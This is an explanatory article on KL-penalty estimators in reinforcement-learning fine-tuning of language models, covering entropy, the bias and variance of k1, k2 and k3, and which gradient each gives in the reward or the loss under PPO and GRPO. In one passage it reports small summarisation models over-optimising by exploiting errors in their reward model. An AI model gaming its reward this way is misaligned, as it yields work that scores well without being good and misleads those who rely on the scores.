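# KL estimators in policy-gradient fine-tuning of language models, and their effects on entropy

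## What is the KL penalty, and why does it affect entropy?

Reinforcement learning is a standard way to fine-tune a large language model after it has learned to predict text. The model generates responses to a prompt, a scoring procedure gives each response a number called the reward, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward responses more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a second model trained on people's judgements of which response is better. For mathematics and programming, it can come from a program that checks the answer. Many developers also apply a penalty that grows as the model departs from a frozen earlier copy of itself. They measure this departure with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which quantifies how much one probability distribution differs from another.

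The model in training is the policy, written π: a probability distribution over the next token (a word or piece of a word) and, token by token, over whole responses. The frozen copy is the reference model, π_ref. For a response y with reward R(y), training aims to maximise

E_π[R(y)] − β KL(π || π_ref)

where E_π is an average over responses sampled from the policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. Everything here also depends on the prompt, which the formulas leave out.

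In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied this objective to a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. They wanted the penalty to act as an entropy bonus, keeping the outputs varied, and to keep the policy in the range where the reward model's scores were still valid. In tasks where people judged only the style of a text, the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic. Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, so in some experiments they raised β whenever the measured KL exceeded a target and lowered it whenever the KL fell below, by at most 2% per update. This controlled the divergence directly but affected entropy only indirectly.

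### How a reward changes the policy

Sampling a token is not a differentiable operation, so the optimiser cannot trace the reward back through it. Policy-gradient methods get round this with the identity ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇log π(y), where ∇ is the derivative with respect to the model's parameters:

∇E_π[R] = Σ_y R(y) ∇π(y) = E_π[R(y) ∇log π(y)]

Policy-gradient training finds, for each sampled response, the direction in parameter space that raises its log-probability, multiplies that direction by the reward, and averages over the samples. If rewards are 0 or 1, this never directly lowers the probability of a bad response. In practice, training therefore subtracts a baseline b, roughly the average reward, from each reward R. The difference R − b is called the advantage. The update then makes a response more probable if its reward is above average and less probable if it is below.

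Subtracting the baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the average of ∇log π under π is zero:

E_π[∇log π(y)] = Σ_y π(y) · ∇π(y)/π(y) = Σ_y ∇π(y) = ∇ Σ_y π(y) = ∇1 = 0

Probabilities always sum to one, so a parameter change that raises some of them must lower others by the same total. For a constant b, the term b∇log π therefore adds zero to the expected gradient. This argument requires that the samples come from the policy whose log-probability is differentiated and that b not vary with y.

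Unlike an ordinary reward, the KL penalty depends on the model's parameters, because it contains log π. Differentiating it therefore produces an extra term, but that term is a multiple of the average of ∇log π, which is zero. *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (2023) derives the resulting gradient, which is the standard policy gradient with the penalty treated as part of the reward.

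Without a KL penalty, the objective does not reward the policy for producing varied responses. The expected reward is an average of the rewards of individual responses, weighted by their probabilities, so putting all the probability on the best response maximises it. If several responses are equally good, spreading probability among them does not increase the expected reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* calls this distribution collapse and treats it as a flaw in the objective that a better optimiser would not fix.

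### Entropy and the two directions of KL

Entropy puts a number on variety:

H(π) = −Σ_y π(y) log π(y) = −E_π[log π(y)]

Entropy is the average negative log-probability a policy assigns to its own outputs, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A policy that spreads its probability evenly over four tokens has an entropy of log 4, or 1.386 nats, and a policy that always emits the same token has an entropy of zero. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines entropy over whole generations, whereas the curves in training reports often show an average over token positions. By the chain rule of probability, the entropy of a response is the expected sum of the next-token entropies along it, so the two figures can differ by a factor of hundreds. Neither figure measures quality. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) points out that low entropy means a model's continuations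 are predictable to the model, whether or not they are correct.

The KL divergence compares two distributions and is not symmetric. Reverse KL takes its average over the policy's samples:

KL(π || π_ref) = E_π[log π(y) − log π_ref(y)]

Reverse KL, KL(π || π_ref), penalizes the policy for producing responses that the reference model would rarely produce. If the policy gives any probability to a response that has zero probability under π_ref, the penalty is infinite. Forward KL, KL(π_ref || π) = E_ref[log π_ref(y) − log π(y)], averages over the reference model's samples, so it penalizes the policy for giving too little probability to responses that the reference model does produce.

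If the reference model gives two answers with probability ½ each and the policy gives only the first, the reverse KL is only log 2, about 0.69 nats, but the forward KL is infinite because the policy gives the second answer zero probability. In *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, Lambert uses the usual labels, "mode-seeking" for reverse KL and "mass-covering" for forward KL, and notes that ordinary supervised fine-tuning minimises a forward KL towards its training data. The RLHF objective penalises the reverse KL. Terminology varies between papers (*Probe with Participation Trophies* calls KL(π || π_ref) the forward KL), so checking which model supplies the samples is safer than relying on the name.

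### The entropy bonus inside the penalty

Splitting the logarithm in the reverse KL gives −H(π) − E_π[log π_ref(y)], and multiplying by −β turns the penalty into two separate incentives:

−β KL(π || π_ref) = β H(π) + β E_π[log π_ref(y)]

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) writes the classical RLHF objective in this form, with β log π_ref as a small reward on every token and the entropy as a separate term. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (OpenAI, 2020) says the KL term "acts as an entropy bonus", which describes the first half of the expression.

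The second half of the penalty, E_π[log π_ref], works against the entropy term. Taken alone, it is largest when the policy always emits the reference model's single most probable response, which gives the policy zero entropy. The two halves balance where π equals π_ref and the divergence is zero. The second half is constant only if the reference model is uniform, giving all V possible outputs the same probability. The penalty is then β(log V − H(π)), which acts purely as an entropy bonus. With any other reference model, the penalty pulls the policy's entropy towards the reference model's, whether it starts above or below.

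The KL penalty can lower entropy, as an example with four tokens shows. Suppose the reference model gives them probabilities 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, for an entropy of 0.168 nats, and the policy is uniform, with an entropy of 1.386 nats. The reverse KL is 2.075 nats. Entropy is at its maximum when the policy is uniform, so its gradient is zero and the initial update comes entirely from the log π_ref term, which raises the first token's probability and lowers the other three. Without a reward, gradient descent on the penalty moves the policy to the reference model, and entropy falls by nearly 90%. If the policy instead starts with probability 0.97 on the second token and 0.01 on each of the others, its entropy already equals the reference model's, but the KL is 4.39 nats. To reach the reference model, it has to shift probability from the second token to the first, and its entropy must rise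 above log 2 (0.69 nats) before falling again.

Peaked reference models occur in practice. Ziegler and colleagues sharpened the language model before training by dividing its logits (the raw scores from which it computes probabilities) by a temperature below 1, which was 0.7 in the style tasks. The penalty then discouraged the policy from moving away from a model less varied than the original GPT-2.

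Fine-tuning usually starts from the reference model, so at first the KL is zero and the policy has the same entropy as the reference. Maximising reward then tends to lower the policy's entropy, and the penalty mostly resists that fall, which is why people have found it useful to describe the penalty as an "entropy bonus".

Removing the second half of the penalty, the log π_ref term, shows how much it matters. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) trained Pythia models of 1 and 2.8 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with a length-normalised entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which suited KL-penalised training, every run of the smaller model over-optimised, meaning that it exploited errors in the reward model. At 10⁻⁷ the smaller model reached a win rate of about 50% against human-written summaries, with GPT-4o-mini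 as the judge, but a run with the bonus set to zero did about as well. No version of the larger model beat its starting point. Entropy rose in the runs that failed, so the bonus was adding variety without making the summaries better. The experiment covers only small models and a single task, but the result fits the algebra, because H(π) depends only on how spread out the probability is, and only the log π_ref term favours plausible responses.

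### PPO and GRPO

The two dominant families of algorithms for this kind of training put the penalty in different places. The older is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), a general method that clips each update to remove the incentive to move the policy too far from the version that generated the samples. In PPO-style RLHF, the penalty is part of the reward. Each token receives −β(log π − log π_ref), and the last token also receives the reward model's score for the whole response. A second network, the critic, learns to predict the remaining reward from a partial response, and its predictions serve as the baseline. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the critic was as large as the policy.

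The 2017 paper also allows an entropy bonus, added to the objective to ensure enough exploration. Many PPO implementations include one, but it has worked poorly with language models. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) reports that the bonus needed its own clipping threshold and that changing this threshold by only 10% made training fail. The paper does not recommend using the bonus.

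Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, removes the critic. For each question, the policy generates a group of responses (64 in that work), and the advantage of a response is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token of the response gets the same advantage. GRPO also moves the KL penalty from the reward into the loss, with β = 0.04. The stated reason is that this keeps the advantage calculation simple, but it also changes how the penalty affects the parameters. In the reward, the KL estimate is a number that weights ∇log π, whereas in the loss, the optimiser differentiates the estimate itself, and the two methods can give different gradients.

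GRPO's published objective consists of the clipped reward term and the KL term, with no separate entropy bonus, so H(π) enters only through the decomposition above. If an implementation of the KL term loses the entropy part, no other term in the objective replaces it. *Targeted Exploration via Unified Entropy Control for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) claims that GRPO has no mechanism for regulating entropy in either direction. That is too strong for a run with β above zero, though the KL term offers no way to choose an entropy level other than the reference model's.

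One can add the entropy bonus back, as *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) did for both PPO and GRPO, but its strength is hard to set. *Magistral* (2025) reports two runs of a 3-billion-parameter model with the same bonus coefficient. Entropy dropped in the run on mathematics alone and exploded in the run on a mixture of mathematics and code.

*ReToolSQL* (2026) describes training a Gemma 4 E4B model to write database queries with no KL penalty (β = 0). The model's entropy fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps and stayed low. In a second run, β started at 0.005 and was reduced to 0.001 at step 40 and to zero at step 80. Entropy fell more slowly, and accuracy kept improving well after it had levelled off in the first run. This is one comparison on one model, and some developers accept the risk of training without the penalty. Lambert lists GLM-5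 and the Kimi models among recent systems that do so.

### Why the divergence has to come from samples

The KL divergence between two language models is a sum over every possible response, and the number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and the continuations in the style tasks of Ziegler and colleagues were 24 tokens long, so there are about 10¹¹³ possible responses. *DeepSeekMath* allowed responses of up to 1,024 tokens. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), a study of how the choice of KL estimate affects training, gives this combinatorial growth as the reason exact computation is infeasible.

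The chain rule helps only in part. It turns the divergence between whole responses into an expected sum of next-token divergences:

KL(π || π_ref) = E_π[Σ_t KL(π(· | h_t) || π_ref(· | h_t))]

where h_t is the prompt together with the tokens generated before position t. Each inner divergence is a sum over one vocabulary, which a computer can carry out if it has both models' full output distributions at that position. The outer average still runs over all the texts the policy might have written so far, and for that there is no substitute for sampling.

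Most implementations sample the inner part as well. For each position they keep two numbers, the probabilities that π and π_ref assigned to the token the policy produced, and the simplest estimate is the difference of their logarithms. In the four-token case, drawing the first token gives log(0.25/0.97) = −1.36, and drawing any other gives log(0.25/0.01) = 3.22. The average over the four equally likely draws is the correct 2.075, but no single draw is close to it, and one in four is negative, although a divergence never is. The alternative estimators k2 and k3 were introduced because of this scatter, and they apply different formulas to the same two probabilities.

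## How accurately does each estimator measure the KL divergence?

The three formulas come from John Schulman's blog post *Approximating KL Divergence* (2020), in which he judged estimators by their bias and variance. Bias is the gap between an estimator's average and the true divergence, and variance measures how widely single estimates scatter around that average. Drawing more samples reduces the scatter of their mean but leaves the bias unchanged.

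### Deriving k1, k2 and k3

All three estimators use the ratio r = π_ref(y)/π(y) for a token or response y that the policy has sampled. The simplest is the difference log π(y) − log π_ref(y), whose average is the reverse KL by definition:

k1 = −log r

To see why single values scatter so much, write r = 1 + δ. The average of δ under the policy is zero, because

E_π[r] = Σ_y π(y) · π_ref(y)/π(y) = Σ_y π_ref(y) = 1

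When the two models are close, δ is small and −log(1 + δ) is approximately −δ + δ²/2. The −δ term averages to zero, so the divergence comes from δ²/2 and smaller terms. But when δ = 0.1, −δ is twenty times as large in magnitude as δ²/2, so a single k1 value is nearly all noise, and close to half of the values are negative.

Squaring the logarithm removes the noisy term:

k2 = ½(log r)² ≈ δ²/2

The k2 estimator, ½(log r)², is never negative, but its average is not the KL divergence. Schulman explained why the error is small using f-divergences, a family of distances of the form E_π[f(r)], where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. For two nearby distributions, every smooth f-divergence is approximately f″(1) times the same quadratic function of the difference between their parameters. The reverse KL has f(x) = −log x and k2 has f(x) = ½(log x)², and f″(1) = 1 for both, so the two nearly agree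 when the distributions are close. The average of k2 is not strictly an f-divergence, because ½(log x)² is convex only for x below e (about 2.72). The approximation still holds because it needs only the curvature at x = 1, but it doesn't guarantee a small error when the models are far apart.

The third estimator removes the noise without introducing a bias. It uses a control variate, a quantity with a known average that tends to be low when the estimate is high. Since r − 1 averages zero, k1 + λ(r − 1) has the correct average for any constant λ. The λ with the lowest variance depends on both distributions and is hard to calculate, so Schulman set λ = 1:

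k3 = r − 1 − log r

The added r − 1 equals δ, so it cancels the −δ in k1. It also makes k3 non-negative, because the logarithm is concave and so log r never exceeds its tangent at r = 1, which is the line r − 1. k3 is the gap between the two, and it is zero only when r = 1, where both models give the sample the same probability.

In the earlier four-token example, the policy is uniform and the true KL is 2.075 nats. There, k1 is −1.36 for the first token and 3.22 for any other, k2 is 0.92 and 5.18, and k3 is 1.52 and 2.26. Both k1 and k3 average to the true KL, but the standard deviation is 1.98 for k1 and 0.32 for k3. The average of k2 is 4.12, almost double the true value.

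### The Gaussian test

Schulman compared the estimators on normal distributions, for which the KL has a simple formula. He drew ten million samples from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, which served as the policy. The reference distribution had the same variance and a mean of 0.1 in one test and 1 in the other.

| True KL | k1: standard deviation ÷ true KL | k2: standard deviation ÷ true KL | k3: standard deviation ÷ true KL | Bias of k2 |
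|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 20 | 1.42 | 1.42 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.73 | 1.7 | 25% |

The estimators k1 and k3 are unbiased in both tests. At a true KL of 0.005, reducing the standard error to 10% of the true value takes 40,000 samples with k1 and about 200 with k3. At a true KL of 0.5, it takes 400 with k1 and about 290 with k3, so k3 loses most of its advantage. Schulman concluded from these two cases that k3 "appears to be a strictly better estimator" than k2. *A Comedy of Estimators* says people often prefer k3 to k1 in practice because it has lower variance.

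Mean-squared error is the squared bias plus the variance. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, measured it on distributions over 100 options, averaging each result over 100 simulations. k2 had a lower error than k1 with few samples, but as the number of samples grew, its error levelled off because of its bias while k1's kept falling. Overall, k3 had a lower error than k1. They built the policy by adding standard normal noise to the reference model's logits, which implies a true KL of about 0.5. Their experiment therefore largely repeats Schulman's second case and does not test larger divergences.

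The bias of k2 matters at smaller sample sizes when the models are further apart. In the Gaussian test, k1 has a lower mean-squared error than k2 above 16 samples when the true KL is 0.5, but only above about 64 million samples when the true KL is 0.005.

AlpacaFarm, an open-source library for RLHF, dealt with negative estimates more crudely, by replacing every negative k1 value with zero, as Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023) describe in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*. Clamping reduces the variance but makes the estimate too high on average, because the negative values bring the average of k1 down to the true KL. The bias is largest, relative to the true KL, when the policy has barely moved. In the Gaussian test, clamping would make the average estimate 40% too high at a true KL of 0.5 and about 8.5 times the true value at 0.005.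 Since k3 is never negative, there is little reason to clamp k1 merely to avoid negative numbers.

### When the variance of k3 grows

Schulman's tests stop at a true KL of 0.5, but the variances in his set-up are simple enough to calculate by hand for larger values. If KL is the true value, k1 has variance 2KL and k3 has variance e^(2KL) − 1 − 2KL. The two variances are equal at a KL of about 0.63. At a KL of 2, the standard deviation is equal to the true value for k1 and 3.5 times the true value for k3.

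The comparison for any pair of distributions follows from a result that Amini, Vieira and Cotterell proved in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (2025). The covariance between k1 and r − 1 is minus the sum of the reverse and forward KL, so

Var(k3) = Var(k1) + Var(r) − 2[KL(π || π_ref) + KL(π_ref || π)]

The variance of k3 is lower than that of k1 only if Var(r) is less than twice the sum of the two divergences. Because r averages 1, its variance is

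Var(r) = E_π[r²] − 1 = Σ_y π_ref(y)²/π(y) − 1 = χ²(π_ref || π)

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, another measure of the difference between distributions. Hence E_π[r²] = 1 + χ²(π_ref || π). *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves this identity for probability ratios in general. For nearby models, each KL is about half of χ², and the subtraction cancels almost all of the variance of k1.

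When the policy is far from the reference model, k3 can have very high variance. Suppose the policy has almost dropped a token y that the reference model still uses. That token adds roughly π_ref(y) to the average of k3, however rarely the policy samples it, but it adds roughly π_ref(y)²/π(y) to the average of k3², which grows without limit as π(y) approaches zero. For k1, the token adds π(y)(log r)² to the average of the square, which shrinks to zero. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) analyses single-sample estimates of f-divergences in the same way and identifies rare tokens with large ratios as the dominant source of variance.

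Policies drop tokens in this way during entropy collapse, when entropy falls towards zero in training. Take a reference model that is uniform over four tokens and a policy that concentrates on one of them, dividing the remaining probability equally among the other three:

| Probability of the policy's top token | True KL | Standard deviation of k1 | Standard deviation of k3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.09 |
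| 0.97 | 1.22 | 0.78 | 3.44 |
| 0.9997 | 1.38 | 0.16 | 43 |

As the policy collapses, k1 becomes more precise and k3 becomes much less precise. In the last row, k3 is 0.64 when the policy samples its top token and about 2,490 when it samples any other. A batch of 1,000 samples has a 74% chance of containing only the top token, in which case the average of k3 is less than half the true KL. With one rare token in the batch, the average rises to 3.1. Unbiasedness guarantees only that these errors cancel over infinitely many batches. During training, k3 would usually make the policy look closer to the reference model than it is, with occasional spikes in the estimate.

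Amini and colleagues observed the problem with real language models. They fine-tuned a copy of a GPT-2 model trained on film reviews to generate positive ones, and used the original as the reference. They drew 4,000 responses to each of 512 prompts and computed the estimators from the probabilities of whole responses. With one sample at a time, after aggregation over the prompts, k1 averaged 6.76 with a standard deviation of 0.16, while k3 averaged 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. The extreme values often came from negative reviews, which the original model readily generated but the fine-tuned model almost never did. Choosing λ from 1,000 samples instead of fixing it at 1 removed the instability, but the standard deviation was still 0.16, no better than for k1.

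They attribute the low average of k3 to numerical instability in computing r, but a sample that misses the rare, large values of r would also give a low average. At a KL near 7, r is close to zero for most responses, so k3 is about k1 − 1 for those responses. Without the rare large ratios, k3 would average about 5.76. The measured average of 6.28 lies between that and the true value.

The ratio for a whole response is the product of its token ratios, so it can be far more extreme than any one of them. GRPO applies k3 to each token separately, which makes the problem much milder. In Sun and colleagues' experiments with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the best-performing policies had a true KL of only about 0.05 to 0.12 per token, a range in which k3 generally works well. That average can still include a few positions where the policy has cut a token's probability to almost zero. Large ratios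 can also cause numerical overflow, which *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (2025) prevents by softly clipping them above a threshold. Clipping limits the variance of k3 but biases the estimate, because r − 1 no longer averages exactly zero.

### Truncated sampling

Software often restricts which tokens a model may sample. Top-k sampling allows only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling allows only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches p. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one. Either method breaks the argument that r − 1 averages zero, because that argument requires summing π_ref(y) over every token the reference model can produce. Amini and colleagues state in a footnote that any response the policy cannot produce must also have zero probability under the reference model.

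Let S be the set of allowed tokens, and let π(S) and π_ref(S) be the total probabilities that the two models give it. If the code computes r from the policy's original probabilities, the sampled average is

E[r] = Σ_{y in S} [π(y)/π(S)] · π_ref(y)/π(y) = π_ref(S)/π(S)

The average of r equals 1 only if both models give the allowed set S the same total probability. If the code uses the rescaled probabilities instead, the average of r is π_ref(S), and k3 underestimates the truncated policy's divergence by the probability the reference model gives the excluded tokens.

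One policy in the table gives its top token probability 0.97. Top-p sampling with p = 0.95 would allow only that token, so the truncated policy's true KL from the uniform reference is log 4, or 1.39 nats. With probabilities rescaled after truncation, k1 is 1.39 on every draw, but k3 is 0.64. The k3 estimate is too low by 0.75, the reference probability of the three excluded tokens, and more samples won't reduce this error. With the original probabilities, k1 is also slightly too low, at 1.36, because the samples come from the truncated policy and the probabilities from the original one.

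### Summing over the vocabulary

The control variate adjusts a noisy value from one sampled token. Amini and colleagues remove the noise of that token's draw altogether. At each position of a sampled response, they replace k1 with its average over the whole vocabulary, which is the inner divergence in the chain rule:

KL estimate = Σ_t Σ_v π(v | h_t) log [π(v | h_t)/π_ref(v | h_t)]

where v runs over the vocabulary and h_t is again the text before position t. Statisticians call this Rao-Blackwellisation: replacing an estimate with its conditional average, given part of the random outcome. The overall average stays the same, and the variance can only fall or stay equal. Each inner sum is a KL divergence, so the estimate is also never negative. The variance that remains comes from the choice of response, since different responses lead to different positions h_t. In the four-token examples,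 with only one position, the estimate is exact on every draw.

On the film reviews, this method reduced the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11 with one sample, cutting the variance by about half, and from 0.05 to 0.03 with ten samples. The average stayed at 6.76. This is a moderate improvement over k1. The method also avoids the large ratios that destabilise k3, because r appears only inside a logarithm.

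Summing over the vocabulary adds little arithmetic. Sampling a token already requires the policy to compute a score for every vocabulary entry, which takes more computation than the sum, so Amini and colleagues find that the running time grows at the same rate as for k1. Memory is a greater obstacle. With GPT-2's vocabulary, a response of 1,024 tokens involves about 51 million probabilities per model, compared with 1,024 for k1. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, propose computing the sum exactly for the k most probable tokens and estimating the rest from one token sampled outside that set. The resulting estimator is unbiased for any k, and its memory use grows with k instead of vocabulary size.

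These comparisons concern the estimate's value, but training depends on its gradient. Tang and Munos show that an estimate can have the correct average and still give the wrong gradient when differentiated.

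## What gradient does each estimator give in the reward and in the loss?

PPO-style RLHF puts the KL estimate in the reward, and GRPO puts it in the loss. For a single token sampled from the current policy, each method computes only one part of the gradient of the average estimate. Whether that part matches the true KL gradient on average depends on the estimator.

### The two parts of the gradient

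Let k(y) be any of the three estimates for a token y. Its average under the policy is Σ_y π(y)k(y), and the model's parameters enter this sum twice. They affect k(y), which contains log π(y), and they affect π(y), which determines how often each token comes up. The product rule therefore gives two terms:

∇E_π[k] = E_π[∇k(y)] + E_π[k(y) ∇log π(y)]

Tang and Munos call the first term the path-wise derivative and the second the score function derivative.

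Using k as a loss gives only the first term of the gradient. The software draws a batch of tokens, computes k for each, averages the results and differentiates the average. This differentiation treats the tokens as fixed, so it omits the effect of the policy on which tokens are drawn. With an ordinary reward, it would omit the entire gradient, because R(y) does not contain the model's parameters. Its derivative is zero for every sample, even though the expected reward depends on the policy.

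A KL penalty in the reward gives only the second term. The software treats the estimate as a constant (called "detaching" it or "stopping the gradient") and uses it to weight ∇log π(y), just as it uses the reward.

The correct gradient comes from applying the product rule to k1 = −log r, whose average is the reverse KL by definition. Since π_ref is frozen, ∇k1 is just ∇log π, which averages to zero, and only the second term remains:

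∇KL(π || π_ref) = E_π[−log r · ∇log π]

The forward KL is simpler to differentiate, because its average is over the reference model's samples and those do not depend on the parameters. Its gradient is −Σ_y π_ref(y)∇log π(y). Writing π_ref as rπ turns this into an average over the policy's samples, and adding ∇log π, which averages to zero, gives

∇KL(π_ref || π) = E_π[(1 − r) ∇log π]

Both gradients are averages of ∇log π with a weight on each token. The weight is −log r for the reverse KL and 1 − r for the forward KL.

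### The six combinations

With k1 in the reward, the weight is −log r, which gives the reverse-KL gradient exactly. Putting k1 in the loss instead gives every token a weight of 1, so the average gradient is zero. This weight doesn't depend on the reference model, so the penalty cannot pull the policy towards it. In a policy-gradient update, adding βk1 to the loss is the same as subtracting β from every advantage, which only shifts the baseline.

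Differentiating k2 = ½(log r)² brings down a factor of log r, and the derivative of log r is −∇log π:

∇k2 = log r · (−∇log π) = −log r · ∇log π

Using k2 in the loss gives the reverse-KL gradient, even though k2 is a biased estimate of the KL. On every sample, this gradient equals the one from using k1 in the reward.

For k3 = r − 1 − log r, the derivative of r is −r∇log π, so

∇k3 = −r∇log π + ∇log π = (1 − r)∇log π

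which is the forward-KL gradient. GRPO's loss term therefore estimates the reverse KL, but its gradient reduces the forward KL.

In the reward, k3 has a weight of r − 1 − log r. The −log r part gives the reverse-KL gradient, and the r − 1 part gives the forward-KL gradient with its sign reversed. The penalty therefore pushes the policy to reduce its reverse KL with the reference model but increase its forward KL.

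The remaining combination, k2 in the reward, has a weight of ½(log r)². The gradient of E_π[k2] is the sum of a reward part and a loss part, and the loss part is the reverse-KL gradient. The reward part is therefore the gradient of E_π[k2] − KL(π || π_ref), which is the value bias of k2. Minimising this penalty lowers the bias, even when it is already negative, and does not necessarily reduce the divergence.

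| Estimator | Place | Weight on ∇log π | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | reward | −log r | reverse KL (correct) |
| k1 | loss | 1 | zero |
| k2 | reward | ½(log r)² | value bias of k2 |
| k2 | loss | −log r | reverse KL (correct) |
| k3 | reward | r − 1 − log r | reverse KL minus forward KL |
| k3 | loss | 1 − r | forward KL |

Tang and Munos derived all three loss gradients in June 2025. They showed that differentiating k2 gives the reverse-KL gradient, and noted that a detached log-ratio multiplied by log π gives the same one. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, first posted in October 2025, gave a general rule for converting a loss into a reward penalty, in which the weight is the derivative of the estimate with respect to log π. They present their proof that k1 in the reward is equivalent to k2 in the loss as the first, despite Tang and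 Munos's earlier results. *A Comedy of Estimators*, from December 2025, derived the gradients of k1 and k3 in both the reward and the loss, and identified the reversed forward-KL term that k3 adds in the reward.

Liu and colleagues trace the use of k3 in GRPO's loss to its reputation as an unbiased estimator of the KL value. But an unbiased estimate of the value doesn't guarantee a correct gradient. Of the three estimators, only k2 gives the correct gradient in the loss, even though it is the only one whose value is biased.

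### Equal gradients, different updates

k1 in the reward and k2 in the loss give the same gradient on each sample, but swapping one for the other can change training because a penalty in the reward is processed with the reward, including baseline subtraction, while a penalty in the loss is not. Subtracting a baseline from the KL term reduces its noise. Tang and Munos identify the true KL as a near-optimal baseline. Computing it requires summing over every possible output, so they approximate it with the average log-ratio of the other samples in the batch. Leaving out the sample itself keeps the gradient unbiased.

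Normalisation also changes the strength of the penalty relative to the reward. GRPO divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, but doesn't divide the KL term in the loss. Suppose one response in ten earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0. The standard deviation is 0.3, so the reward's gradient becomes about 3.3 times as large. The KL gradient stays the same, so the penalty is only as strong as a coefficient of 0.3β would make it without normalisation. If the KL estimate is in the reward before normalisation, both are divided by the same number and β still sets their relative weight. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend including the KL estimate in the reward before normalising.

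The loss also gives the right gradient if the code computes the KL by summing over the whole vocabulary instead of sampling a token. Each term is then explicitly multiplied by π(v), so automatic differentiation applies the full product rule, including the derivative of π(v) that it misses when the weights come from sampling.

### Why the control variate determines the k3 gradient

Schulman's control variate, r − 1, can enter with any coefficient λ without changing the average estimate:

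k_λ = −log r + λ(r − 1)

Setting λ = 0 gives k1 and λ = 1 gives k3. Differentiating gives

∇k_λ = (1 − λr)∇log π

The term from the 1 averages to zero, and the average of −λr∇log π is λ times the forward-KL gradient. When k_λ is in the loss, the pull towards the reference model is therefore proportional to λ. Doubling λ doubles the pull, and a negative λ pushes the policy away, although λ does not affect the average estimate. The pull comes entirely from the term that Schulman added to reduce noise, which is why Tang and Munos call the regularising effect of k3 in the loss "completely incidental".

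Tuning λ for accuracy and then differentiating the estimate can therefore weaken the penalty. The covariance result that Amini, Vieira and Cotterell proved implies that the λ with the lowest variance is the sum of the two KL divergences divided by χ²(π_ref || π). That ratio is close to 1 when the models are close. As the policy gives less and less probability to tokens that the reference model still uses, χ² grows much faster than the two divergences, so the best λ falls towards zero and the penalty weakens relative to k3.

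When k_λ is used in the reward, it gives the reverse-KL gradient minus λ times the forward-KL gradient. The control variate therefore biases the gradient unless λ = 0.

### Using an estimate in both places

Adding the reward and loss gradients of k_λ cancels the forward-KL terms and leaves the reverse-KL gradient. This works for any unbiased estimator, because the two gradients are the two product-rule terms in the gradient of the average estimate. *A Comedy of Estimators* proposes using the estimator in both the reward and the loss to correct the gradient in on-policy training. Both uses need the same β, and the estimate in the reward must be detached.

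Using the estimator in both the reward and the loss doesn't correct the gradient for k2. The update then follows the gradient of E_π[k2], which is not the reverse KL. The k2 term in the loss already gives the correct gradient, so adding k2 to the reward introduces an error.

With k3, the two weights add up to something familiar:

(r − 1 − log r) + (1 − r) = −log r

Using k3 in both the reward and the loss gives every sample exactly the same weight as using k1 in the reward alone, so k3's lower variance as an estimate does not reduce gradient noise. Using k1 in both places gives a weight of 1 − log r, which has the same effect on average but usually adds noise when the models are close. These identities hold before any baseline or normalisation. An implementation that processes the KL term in the reward separately will no longer match them exactly.

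### A three-token example

Suppose the reference model assigns probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three tokens, and the policy assigns them 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02. Relative to the reference model, the policy produces the first token too often and the other two too rarely. The reverse KL is 0.377 nats.

When a softmax turns logits into probabilities, the derivative of log π(y) with respect to the logit of token j is 1 − π(j) if y = j, and −π(j) otherwise. Averaging over the policy's samples with weights c(y) gives a simple rule:

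gradient for logit j = π(j) · (c(j) − average of c)

Gradient descent on the penalty lowers the logits of tokens with above-average weights and raises the others. The table gives the average gradient for each combination and the probability of token 1 after one descent step of size 1 on the logits, with no reward.

| Penalty | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Probability of token 1 after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
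| k1 in the reward or k2 in the loss | 0.190 | −0.136 | −0.054 | 0.868 |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.900 |
| k3 in the loss | 0.400 | −0.220 | −0.180 | 0.830 |
| k3 in the reward | −0.210 | 0.084 | 0.126 | 0.924 |
| k2 in the reward | −0.095 | 0.048 | 0.047 | 0.912 |

The gradients in the last two rows have the opposite sign from the correct gradient for every token. A descent step on either penalty makes token 1 more probable, which moves the policy further from the reference model.

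The penalties on individual tokens explain the reversal:

| Estimate | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.59 | −1.32 | −2.30 |
| k2 | 0.17 | 0.87 | 2.65 |
| k3 | 0.14 | 1.43 | 6.70 |

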